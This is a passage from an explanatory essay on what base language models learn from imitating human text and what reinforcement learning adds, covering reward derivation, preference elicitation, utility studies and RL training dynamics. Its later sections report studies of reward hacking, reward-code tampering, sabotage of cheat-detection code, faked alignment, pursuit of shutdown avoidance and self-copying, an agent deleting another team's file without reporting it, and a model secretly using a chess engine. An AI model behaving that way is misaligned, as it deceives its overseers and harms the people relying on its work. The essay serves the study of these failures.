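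Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, was trained further as an assistant after pretraining. That training had presumably already made safe, helpful replies more likely, so the model's success on chat and safety is weak evidence about pretraining. Its ranking also changed with its instructions. It matched academic preferences in 77% of pairs when the prompt was written for academic users, but in 30% when the prompt was written for entertainment.

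Li and colleagues then used the derived reward for RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they describe as a base model. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8, although it received no information about which answers were right. The three-token example suggests how this could happen. A model that imitates picks the most likely token 67% of the time, whereas a model that maximises the reward always picks it. If writers choose the right step more often than any particular wrong one, always picking the most likely step removes their occasional mistakes.

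Li and colleagues also prove that with this training, errors grow linearly with length, rather than quadratically as Ross and Bagnell described. But where the favourite is wrong, the training makes the mistake permanent, and Li and colleagues warn that it could amplify a model's biases. It also works only once, because the improved model is already optimal for its own reward. In the sample they print, the original model failed to solve a problem and drifted into nonsense and Python code, while the trained one gave a short solution. They did not compare this with RL on an unrelated reward, so part of the gain may come just from learning to stop.

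Preference data offers a way to separate "better" from "likelier". In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers train a model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. The reward for a token is then

r = β × [ln p(token) after training − ln p(token) before training]

where β is a positive constant that sets the scale. A common phrase is likely both before and after, so its commonness largely cancels, leaving the effect of the preferences. Rafailov and colleagues tried this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model that they had trained to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, somebody who had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 had been offered $38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers altered a correct summary so that the offer was $250,000 and the job was in management. The rewards for individual tokens singled out both errors, even though people had only ever compared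 whole summaries. This is an example and not a measured success rate, and the standard came from people's choices as well as from imitation.

### Wants and mistakes

A deeper difficulty in working out what people want from what they write is that different wants can produce the same words. Suppose a man keeps telling tourists that Sydney is the capital of Australia. He may want to help them but be wrong about the capital, or he may know the capital and want to mislead them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behaviour as the product of a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes the person's biases and mistakes. They show that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

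The man's behaviour fits all of these descriptions, for example:

- He values nothing, and his planner makes him say "Sydney" regardless.
- He values saying "Sydney", and his planner always picks the best option.
- He hates saying "Sydney", and his planner always picks the worst option.

Watching him in more situations may not help, because each description can be made to fit whatever he does next. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. If we reverse both the reward and the way the planner uses it, the new description fits the same behaviour and is hardly any longer, and trivial descriptions like those above tend to be simpler than the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about how people's actions relate to what they want, and that we cannot get these from behaviour alone.

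The exp(Q) formula is one such assumption. It treats mistakes as random, so a mistake that many people make counts as something they want. The derived reward can therefore favour a popular falsehood.

But Armstrong and Mindermann's result is less of an obstacle to learning what people *call* better. They point out that people often agree when they judge one another to be irrational, so they must share some assumptions about wants and mistakes. These judgements are all over the web, in corrections, complaints, advice columns and reviews. A network can predict that the reply to the man's claim will be "no, it's Canberra" without settling what he really wanted.

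### What base models know about good answers

We can therefore show a base model an answer, add the words "I think this claim is", and see whether it continues with "true" or "false", rather than measure how likely it is to write that answer. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, found that simply asking often worked no better than guessing, even with a carefully written prompt. They got much better results by making the model's judgments support one another.

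Their method looks for a set of labels that scores highly on

score = α × sum of ln P(label, given all the other labels) − number of contradictions

where α is a constant that balances the two terms. The search starts with about eight examples that have random labels. It then picks another example, gives it the label that the base model finds most likely given the labels so far, and resolves any contradictions, such as two different answers to one sum both being "true". It keeps the new label if the score improves and sometimes if it doesn't, which lets it escape from a bad start. It can also return to earlier labels and change them.

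Suppose the model has to decide whether honesty is more harmless than lying, and whether writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests. It could consistently answer "yes" to both or "no" to both. But the model has read many uses of the word "harmless", and each "yes" makes the other more likely.

Wen and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 for mathematics and the 70-billion-parameter base version for the other tasks. They fine-tuned each model on the labels it had produced and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on labels from outside the model.

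| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with outside labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer to a tricky question true? | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% |

For the helpfulness task, individual people supplied the outside labels, and the test used the majority view of four people. On the blog posts, human volunteers were right only 60% of the time.

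Wen and colleagues write that they were initially very sceptical of results this good. They repeated the work with a copy of the data that contained no labels, and one of them reproduced it independently with different code and a different base model. Llama may have seen some of these benchmarks in pretraining, and nobody outside Meta can check. Exposure to the benchmarks would not explain the results of another experiment, in which the researchers had the base model of Claude Sonnet 4 label 5,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's own data. They trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train an assistant with RL. On average, this assistant did as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, though it was better at chat and safety and worse at maths and code.

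A further test shows where the standard came from. When the researchers made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better, the method did no better than guessing. It can bring out only a standard that many people share and have written about, not a private one. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory that fits this result. In this theory, the most coherent set of answers is the one that takes the least extra information to describe, given what the pretrained model already predicts.

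This is strong evidence that imitation alone can teach a model what people call true, correct or helpful. It also shows that these judgments differ greatly from the reward in the previous calculations. A base model may be likely to write a popular falsehood, yet label it false when asked whether it is true.

Base models can also judge their own answers. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had pretrained models answer questions and then give the probability that each answer was right. These probabilities were informative, and they improved as the models got larger. This is only partial evidence against Sutton's claim that generative models mostly lack evaluation, because the questions had known answers and he was talking about new ideas.

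None of this makes a base model act on its judgements. In the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4, the judgements began to influence behaviour when the researchers used them as a reward in training.

### Whether models rank outcomes consistently

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for a ranking across many kinds of outcome. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10%, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed pairs of these descriptions to 23 models and asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders.

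To summarise the choices, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency. The model should then choose x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ[(μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this description better. They also had fewer cyclic preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices between each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, on average. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%.

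A lack of circular preferences is only weak evidence that a model has a sense of better and worse, because ranking the descriptions by length would also avoid them. The models' handling of uncertain outcomes is stronger evidence. Larger models came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results, weighted by their odds. This held even when the models had to estimate the odds themselves, as when comparing a Democratic victory in 2028 with victories by particular candidates. To do this, a model has to combine how likely it thinks each result is with how much it values that result, and surface features of the sentences would not produce that.

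Mazeika and colleagues also told a Llama model that it was one of various American politicians and repeated the procedure. Its rankings as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while its rankings as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. One network can therefore produce many different rankings. The ranking a model gives without such an instruction may belong only to the assistant character, not to the network itself.

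The best-known results of the study are its exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They calculated such rates by fitting a curve to the utility of different quantities N of each good:

U(N) = a ln N + b

If two goods have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is exp(difference in b / a). When a is small, meaning that the number of people involved has little effect on the model's choices, even a slight preference can produce a large exchange rate. In a made-up case where a is 0.1 and Japan's b is 0.23 higher than the United States', the exchange rate is exp(2.3), or about 10 to 1. Yet with the variances used above, the model would choose Japan only 59% of the time when the numbers of people are equal.

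Another weakness is that the questions don't let a model reply that two lives matter equally. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, and the choices fit a utility function much better when they average over both orders. They also found that GPT-4o's ranking hardly changed when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, or put a long software log in front. These checks rule out an accident of wording. But every version forced a choice, and the researchers note that GPT-4o may deny favouring any country's people when asked directly. The forced choices may not be a better guide to the model's real standard than that denial.

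Mazeika and colleagues suspect that larger models have more similar rankings because their pretraining data overlaps. But all the models in the study's main list are chat models, and the later training that developers give them also has much in common. Later training can change a ranking. When the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

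One test came a little closer to action by asking models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the ranking carries over from one kind of question to another, although the models didn't have to give anything up to name a painting.

### Points and pain

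*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models would give up points to avoid stipulated pain or gain stipulated pleasure. Each model chose 1, 2 or 3 and got that many points, and the prompt said its goal was to maximise points. All nine models chose 3 every time. The researchers then added to the prompt that choosing 3 would bring a momentary feeling of pain, and varied its intensity from 1 to 10 or from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In a second version, the prompt said that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. They ran each prompt 50 times.

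Four models made at least one clear trade-off: they pursued points when the pain or pleasure was mild and gave them up once it passed some threshold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded most sharply to the numerical pain scale. Each one-unit increase on that scale multiplied its odds of choosing 3 by 0.06, which would reduce a 90% chance to about 35%.

But the results varied between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up points to avoid pain on both scales, but never to gain pleasure. GPT-4o gave up points for pleasure on both scales, but to avoid pain only on the numerical one. Command R+, from the company Cohere, made trade-offs in all four versions, but went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating". Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided any pain and ignored pleasure. Claude 3 Opus often refused to play, sometimes explaining that it would not encourage self-harm.

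Keeling and colleagues attribute much of this to later training for safety and helpfulness. A model trained to discourage harm may avoid any option that mentions pain, and one trained to follow instructions may keep pursuing points. This explanation is plausible, but they did not compare any model with its own base version, so the experiment does not separate the effects of later training from what the models learned by imitation.

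The study also leaves open whether pain motivated the models or whether they only contained information about how it motivates people. Keeling and colleagues draw this distinction themselves. A model might represent in detail how strongly people avoid pain, and use that representation whenever a text calls for a human-like choice, without itself being motivated to avoid pain. Nothing happened to the models after they chose. Balleine's rats had to learn from experience what a food was worth to them, whereas these models responded to the word "pain" immediately, as one would expect if they had learned from human text how people react to it.

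### What models say they like and what they choose

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) designed a test in which choices had modest consequences. They first asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, using three wordings a hundred times each. Claude Sonnet 4 brought up consciousness about 80 times when asked what it would choose if it could select anything, and about 80 times again when offered "complete freedom". Claude Sonnet 3.7 was less consistent, bringing up AI 78 times with the first wording and 39 times with the second.

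The researchers then built a virtual house with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room had letters about the model's favourite topics, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive chores, and criticism of the model. The model first toured all the rooms and read the opening words of each letter, and could then move freely. It had to reply to every letter it opened, so its choice of room determined what it wrote about next.

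In some sessions, the researchers charged the model to enter the rooms. After four letters, the model learned that the room with its favourite topics now cost 20 coins to enter and the room with criticism cost 2. It had 200 coins, enough for ten visits to the first or a hundred to the second. In other sessions, the model earned 2 coins for entering the room with its favourite topics and 20 for entering the room with criticism. A model that cares about the topics should give up some coins for them, but perhaps not an unlimited number.

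Tagliabue and Dung report that, across 90 sessions, what models chose correlated reliably with what they had said they liked, though more clearly for some models and conditions than for others. The models had stated their preferences in separate conversations, so they were not just staying consistent with something they had just written. This is better evidence than the pain experiment that a ranking guides their choices, because the models acted repeatedly and each choice changed what came next. The results fit a character with stable interests, though a sceptic could say that the network only predicts what such a character would say and where it would go.

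Questionnaires gave less reliable results. Tagliabue and Dung adapted a 42-item scale of psychological wellbeing and asked each item in a separate conversation. Irrelevant changes to the prompt, such as asking for a flower emoji after every word, generally changed the models' answers. Many other models refused to take part because their developers had trained them to deny having feelings. Tagliabue and Dung point out that neither a trained denial nor a trained complaint is evidence of whether a model has feelings.

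Neither experiment included a base model, whose choices would probably depend on whose text it seemed to be continuing.

### Signals inside the model

If a model's ranking of outcomes affects its behavior, some internal state should represent how good an outcome is, and changing that state should change what the model does. Mazeika and colleagues found evidence for the first part. Simple probes could predict an outcome's utility from the activity it produced in a model, and they worked better in larger models. But, as with the probes in the maze study, this does not show that the model uses the information. A network trained on many reactions to lottery wins and asteroid strikes would probably represent how people feel about these events even if it didn't use those representations to choose between outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues left intervening on such representations to future work.

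A signal of how well the model's own work is going would be closer to what Sutton has in mind. Wen and colleagues cite research in which probes of reasoning models' internal activity could detect whether the models' reasoning was correct. Such a signal might come from RL, but Kadavath and colleagues' results suggest that pretraining already produces some of it.

Anthropic's experiments with rhymes and with the coin toss each supply evidence that these studies lack. Changing an internal state changed the rhyming word that a model wrote towards, but nothing suggested that the model valued the word. In the coin experiment, the base model surely knew that people consider mass poisoning bad, yet only the finished assistant's predictions shifted away from that outcome. The text gave the base model no reason to write as someone who would mind the poisoning, and its knowledge did not affect its prediction.

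## What training on reward adds to an imitator

Nothing in pretraining makes a model act on its judgements of what is good or bad. Reinforcement learning (RL) connects a judgement to behaviour, because the score for what the model did changes what it will do next time. But RL can only score things the model already does at least occasionally.

### One update on one problem

To train a model on a mathematics problem, developers have it write a group of answers, often 8 or 16. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. GRPO, the RL algorithm behind most of the experiments on mathematics below, then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

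advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

It changes the weights in the direction

sum over the group of [advantage × ∇ ln p(answer)]

Here ∇ ln p(answer) is the change in the weights that most increases the probability of that answer. Researchers call the whole expression a policy gradient.

Suppose the model solves this problem in about one attempt in a thousand. A group of 16 answers then contains a success with a probability of 1 − 0.999^16, or 1.6%. In about 62 groups out of 63, every reward is 0, so the average and every advantage are also 0. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from its attempts on exactly the problems it most needs to learn. In the remaining group, usually exactly one answer is correct, which makes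 the average 0.0625 and the standard deviation 0.24. The correct answer gets an advantage of +3.9 and each wrong one gets −0.26.

Progress speeds up as success becomes more common. In a simplified model with one adjustable number, its log-odds of success, and no division by the standard deviation, each update moves that number by an average amount proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This is about 0.001 when the model succeeds one time in a thousand and 0.25 when it succeeds half the time. Raising p from 0.001 to 0.01 takes about eight times as many updates as raising it from 0.01 to 0.5, and raising it from 0.0001 to 0.001 takes ten times as many again. In practice, an untrained network would succeed too rarely to improve this way, so it needs pretraining before reward can make success common.

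Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a correct answer strengthens even a false start that the model later corrected. Over many answers, false starts also appear in failures, so their effects roughly cancel, and training mostly strengthens whatever distinguishes the successes. A habit such as checking one's work can become more common this way without anyone asking for it.

GRPO judges whether an attempt went better than expected by comparing its reward with the average reward of the model's other attempts at the same problem. Developers discard that average after the update. GRPO does not train a value function, so if the finished model has a running estimate of its own progress, as Sutton thinks an agent should, it must have acquired one as a by-product.

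### Counting the improvement in bits

Byrnes thinks almost all of a language model's ability comes from imitation. In *Foom & Doom 2* he gives "somewhat-made-up" probabilities that a model will write a correct proof of a difficult theorem: 10^−50 before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RL from human or AI feedback, and 30% after RL with verifiable rewards. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, pretraining contributed 156 bits and everything afterwards contributed 8. Byrnes concludes that when a model does something skilful, 99% of the explanation is that people would do the same in similar circumstances.

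His figures give pretraining 95% of the credit, but that share depends mostly on the starting probability. With a longer proof and a starting probability of 10^−250, pretraining's share rises to 99%, even though RL improves the model by the same amount. Much of what pretraining gets credit for here is learning that proofs consist of words and symbols in a sensible order, which nobody disputes. The count is a fair measure of how much blind searching pretraining saves, but a poor one of how much RL matters to someone who needs the proof, since a model that succeeds three times in ten is far more useful than one that succeeds once in a thousand.

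A model can also succeed much more often without learning anything exotic. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it completes the task 0.08% of the time. Raising its success rate on each step to 94% raises the completion rate to 29%, an increase close to the difference between Byrnes's second probability and his last.

Byrnes also argues that training on reward changes the weights relatively little. Training on feedback uses little computation and often includes a penalty for drifting from the pretrained model. He thinks RL with verifiable rewards uses most of its computation to generate attempts and makes relatively few updates, though he accepts that this might change as developers scale RL up. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* objected that RL's share of computation was already growing, so papers from before that growth might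 not stay relevant for long. Cursor, at least, already uses more computation after pretraining than during it.

### Giving the base model more attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which Byrnes cites, measured what base models can do given many attempts. It used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In the earlier example, the base model has a 0.1% chance of solving the problem in one attempt (pass@1) but a 23% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). If RL only makes existing solutions more likely, the base model should catch up with the RL-trained one as k grows.

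On mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, the RL-trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. With 128 attempts each, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in one mathematics benchmark than its RL-trained version. In another experiment, RL raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell. The base models also gave high probabilities to the solutions that the RL-trained models wrote, so they could already produce those solutions.

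Luck could account for some of this. Answers in AIME, a competition for American school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems the base model had solved. In five of the six cases they could judge, at least one attempt contained a valid argument. Results were similar on programming tests, which are much harder to pass by luck.

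A model can lose solutions during RL because probabilities have to add up to 1. If algebra solves most of the training problems and a diagram solves a few, making algebra more likely leaves less probability for diagrams, and the model may stop drawing them. Yue and colleagues made the RL-trained model's choices more random to compensate, but it still fell behind the base model.

More imitation did extend the range of problems a model could solve. A small model fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every number of attempts. This seems to count against Sutton's view, but DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned to reason at length largely through RL, so the small model was imitating a learner trained in the way he recommends.

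These experiments used base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and RL runs that were short by 2026 standards. Each task ended with one answer, whereas leading developers now train models on long tasks with tools. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might produce new abilities. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the leading closed models because the developers don't release the base versions.

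### Getting RL's results without RL

If base models already contain the solutions, a better way of sampling answers from them might achieve what RL does. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raise the model's probability for each whole answer to a power, which favours answers that were already likely. This differs from favouring the most likely next token. Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with a probability of 0.4, and another leads to three answers with a probability of 0.2 each. Normal sampling picks the second opening 60% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers gives 0.16 for the first opening and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for the second, so the first becomes more likely.

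No one can list every possible answer, so the method approximates this by revising a draft. It picks a random point in the draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version based on the probability the model assigns to each version. Without further training, a reward or a checker, the method nearly matched RL on a standard set of mathematics problems and did better than RL on some programming problems. Its answers also varied more than RL's across repeated attempts.

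Constantin Venhoff and colleagues, also in 2025, compared base models with "thinking" models, which write out long reasoning. They identified patterns of internal activity in the base models that accompany particular reasoning steps, such as checking a result, and used a thinking model to determine when to switch each pattern on. Intervening on 12% of the tokens in this way recovered up to 91% of the performance gap between the two kinds of model. They concluded that base models can reason and that thinking models learn when to do it.

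Newer work supports Venhoff and colleagues more than it supports Karan and Du. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of a 4-billion-parameter base model with RL alone. On easier problems, Karan and Du's method raised the base model's accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RL raised it to 84.4%. On AIME problems, the method brought no consistent gain. It worked poorly on long answers, and the share that ended without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. A 2026 follow-up, also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, reports better results from base models when the rewrites start where the model is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues tried a related version on AIME, rewriting mainly where they expected RL to have made a large difference, but it did not help.

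The next experiment generated text with the base model but substituted the RL-trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the 19.3% that the RL-trained model reached alone.

One of those tokens was always the first. The RL-trained model opened its answers with "Alright", and making the base model do the same was enough alone to raise its accuracy to 13.2%, presumably because text that starts that way tends to continue with patient reasoning. The later substitutions added another 5.2 percentage points. Neither simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait" nor the base model's most likely token at the same positions could reproduce this second gain. RL had therefore taught the model something about which word to choose and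 when.

These results fit Byrnes's view that people's writing supplies most of the material. But the borrowed tokens, though few, nearly doubled the length of the base model's answers, because each one affected everything the base model wrote afterwards. The share of tokens that come from imitation is therefore a bad estimate of how much imitation influences the outcome.

### When RL goes beyond the base model

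Cai and colleagues found a way to train models on problems where every attempt in a group fails. They first had each model attempt each problem up to 256 times to find those at the edge of its ability. They then fine-tuned it on a stronger model's worked solutions to about 20 of these problems, which gave it its first successes, and ran RL, which made those successes reliable. They repeated the cycle three times. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5.

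Longer RL alone may also enable a model to solve new problems. In 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model never solved in any number of attempts. Cai and colleagues also cite studies that found more favourable results for RL because they checked the reasoning as well as the final answer.

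So short RL runs on small models mostly make a base model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. We shouldn't assume the same of the models that settled open problems in mathematics in 2026. We have no reason to think their base versions would find the same proofs in 256 attempts, and if they needed a billion, it would mean little to say the proofs were "already present" in the base models.

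### Whether a model comes to want its reward

Byrnes cares how much ability RL creates because he thinks a model that gets its abilities from people also gets their wants. But even a small amount of RL might redirect those wants. Early writers on AI safety often assumed that an agent trained on reward would end up wanting reward.

Alex Turner disputed this in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Reward appears in the update only as a number that multiplies a change in the weights. It strengthens whatever produced the preceding behaviour, and the model need not represent the reward or care about it.

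Three models learning to program might have different goals. One aims for a program that works, another for passing tests, and the third for a high number in the file that stores its score. As long as honest work is the best way to achieve all three goals, the models write the same programs and earn the same rewards, which reinforce those programs equally. Reward cannot favour one goal over another until the goals lead to different actions.

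Turner also pointed out that an agent that has never tampered with its reward has never been rewarded for tampering. This is the same problem as with the answer that had a probability of 0.001, but here it helps the developers. An imitator, however, starts with some probability of doing anything people write about, and people have written a great deal about cheating on tests. It may therefore try things that an agent starting from nothing would never discover.

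Later experiments showed that reward-seeking is not inevitable, as Turner argued, but that it can happen. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks it could game, beginning with flattery and ending with falsifying a checklist. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model without this training never did.

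### The coin at the end of the level

A model can also learn a goal that only coincided with reward during training. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game in which it had to run past obstacles and collect a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they later moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the right-hand end. It could still dodge enemies and jump over gaps, so it had kept its skills but was using them for a goal nobody had intended. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Putting the coin elsewhere in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common.

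In another of their games, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only chests earned reward. Keys were scarce during training, so it made sense to collect every one. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use. GPT-OSS-20B did something similar four years later when it picked up a useless key in a maze, even though its prompt told it to reach a square.

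Langosco's agent had only its rewards to learn from, and those fitted "go right" as well as "get the coin". A developer can tell a language model in the prompt to get the coin, and the model has learned from pretraining what that means. This makes the crudest mistakes less likely, but it doesn't remove them, and it helps less with an aim that is hard to put into a sentence.

Byrnes expects the effect of training on reward to depend on the kind of reward. He divides a base model's behaviour into kindness that would last, kindness that would turn to betrayal given the opportunity, and everything else, such as rudeness and nonsense. If the shares are 60%, 1% and 39%, people who rate answers can mark down the rudeness and nonsense, but they can't distinguish the two sorts of kindness, so training on their ratings leaves the ratio between those two at 60 to 1. RL with verifiable rewards selects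 for success by any means, and Byrnes thinks this favours the kindness that would turn to betrayal. In his view, developers who use it lose some trustworthiness as they gain competence. Better training tasks would reduce that loss, though he doesn't know whether they could eliminate it.

### Comparing ways of training

In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues tested a prediction much like this one in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*. They gave models tasks that might lead them to pursue instrumental goals, which help with almost any aim, such as gaining resources, copying oneself or avoiding shutdown. Models trained heavily with RL, such as OpenAI's o1, showed signs of these goals in about 43% of cases, compared with about 21% for models trained mostly on human feedback.

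This is weak evidence about RL. The models came from different companies and differed in size, data and safety training, and those with heavy RL had also learned from human feedback. The heavy-RL models also tend to plan in more detail, which gives a judge more to object to. The researchers mostly scored what models wrote about imaginary situations.

Anthropic ran a much better controlled experiment on reward hacking, which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues described in November 2025. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) attributes reward hacking to most rewards being proxies, as when a model is rewarded for passing tests rather than for writing a working program. The researchers took a pretrained model, taught it about some ways to cheat, and then ran RL on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to those cheats. In one cheat, the program quits before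 the tests run and reports success.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. Further training on human feedback, using ordinary conversations, made it behave well in that setting, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

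When the researchers told the model in the RL prompt that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, it cheated just as much, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The reward was the same in both cases, but the instruction changed what cheating implied about the sort of character that would do it, as with the insecure code written for a security course. Preventing the cheating altogether also prevented the wider misbehaviour, so RL itself was not the cause.

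This is stronger evidence about goals than most of the earlier work on emergent misalignment, because the model acted on files instead of only answering questions. It does not show how often normal training has this effect, since the researchers gave the model knowledge of the cheats and picked tasks where the cheats would work.

This kind of spread does not require RL. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a set of 8,993 tasks for teaching models to cheat and measuring whether they then cheat elsewhere, and reports that copying examples of low-stakes cheating was enough to spread it. RL changes where the examples come from. In supervised fine-tuning, somebody has to write them or have a model write them, whereas in RL the model can find a cheat that nobody knew was possible and then practise it thousands of times. NIST, the American standards agency, accordingly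 describes reward hacking as a matter of how carefully developers design their training tasks.

### How often current models cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Two of Google's newest models cheated more often, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, and that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least.

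These numbers cannot measure what RL does to a model. Every model on the list is a finished product, with its own pretraining data, fine-tuning and safety training as well as its own RL, and the companies do not publish enough to separate their effects. RL can also reduce cheating, if developers close the loopholes in their tasks or penalise models for using them. OpenAI trains its models heavily with RL and has the lowest rate of cheating, which suggests that more RL does not simply mean more cheating.

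Cheating in a test also doesn't show that a model learned to cheat for reward, since nothing rewards it during the test. Gray Swan's definition is broader than the usual meaning of reward hacking, because it includes crossing a boundary while doing a job as well as tampering with the scorer. Faisal describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. An agent might do this because it cares only about completing the task, or because it failed to check who was using the file.

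The wording of a prompt can greatly change how often models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three prompts. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. With the strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, the overall tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more after being warned, and some of the cheating shifted from searching the web to looking for answers in the testing system itself. The models' weights were the same throughout, so differences in training cannot explain these changes.

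Sometimes the wording of a prompt determines whether anything counts as cheating. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is told that the aim is to measure its ability and then plays chess against a strong program. The model secretly used a chess engine in all 20 games. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model can work out for itself. In five more games, the model never used the engine, and it lost. A model trained to use tools might reasonably have treated its tools as part of its ability, though that doesn't explain why it failed to mention the engine in its final reports.

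The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules forbid. It uses another model to search the records for cheating, and treats its rates as minimums because the search may miss cases. These rates are therefore not comparable with Gray Swan's.

Cheating can also spread between models that learn nothing from reward. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a record of their teammates' submissions. When they knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated even with an empty record. Of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, cheating was still more common among agents that had earlier seen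 an accepted cheat (70%) than among those that had not (32%).

An agent that cared only about acceptance should copy the accepted cheats and avoid the rejected ones. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labeled "accepted", but most also copied one labeled "rejected". The labels had some influence, so the agents were not merely continuing a pattern, but much of their behavior is what one would expect from an imitator that has just read an example.

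## Learning from experience and the alignment of future systems

Language models keep habits they picked up from text even after extensive training on reward. Silver and Sutton propose agents that would learn mostly from the results of their own actions. They point out that an agent trained on the thoughts of people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, while one trained on the thoughts of people 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by running experiments and changing their minds. Silver and Sutton expect an agent that cannot do this to become an echo chamber for existing human knowledge.

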